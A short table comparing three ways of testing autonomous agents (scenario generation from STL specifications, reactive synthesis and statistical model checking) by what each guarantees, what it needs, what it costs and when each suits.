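| Generation from STL rules | Every accepted scenario meets its specification | A specification and starting scenes | Attacks that don't adapt | Engineers want a library of avoidable attacks |
| Synthesis | The test agent obeys in the model | A finite model for a reactive agent | Computation that grows quickly | The test is small and has few possible moves |
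| Statistical checking | The violation rate is probably below a limit | A simulator and a monitor | Thousands of runs for each policy | No usable model exists |
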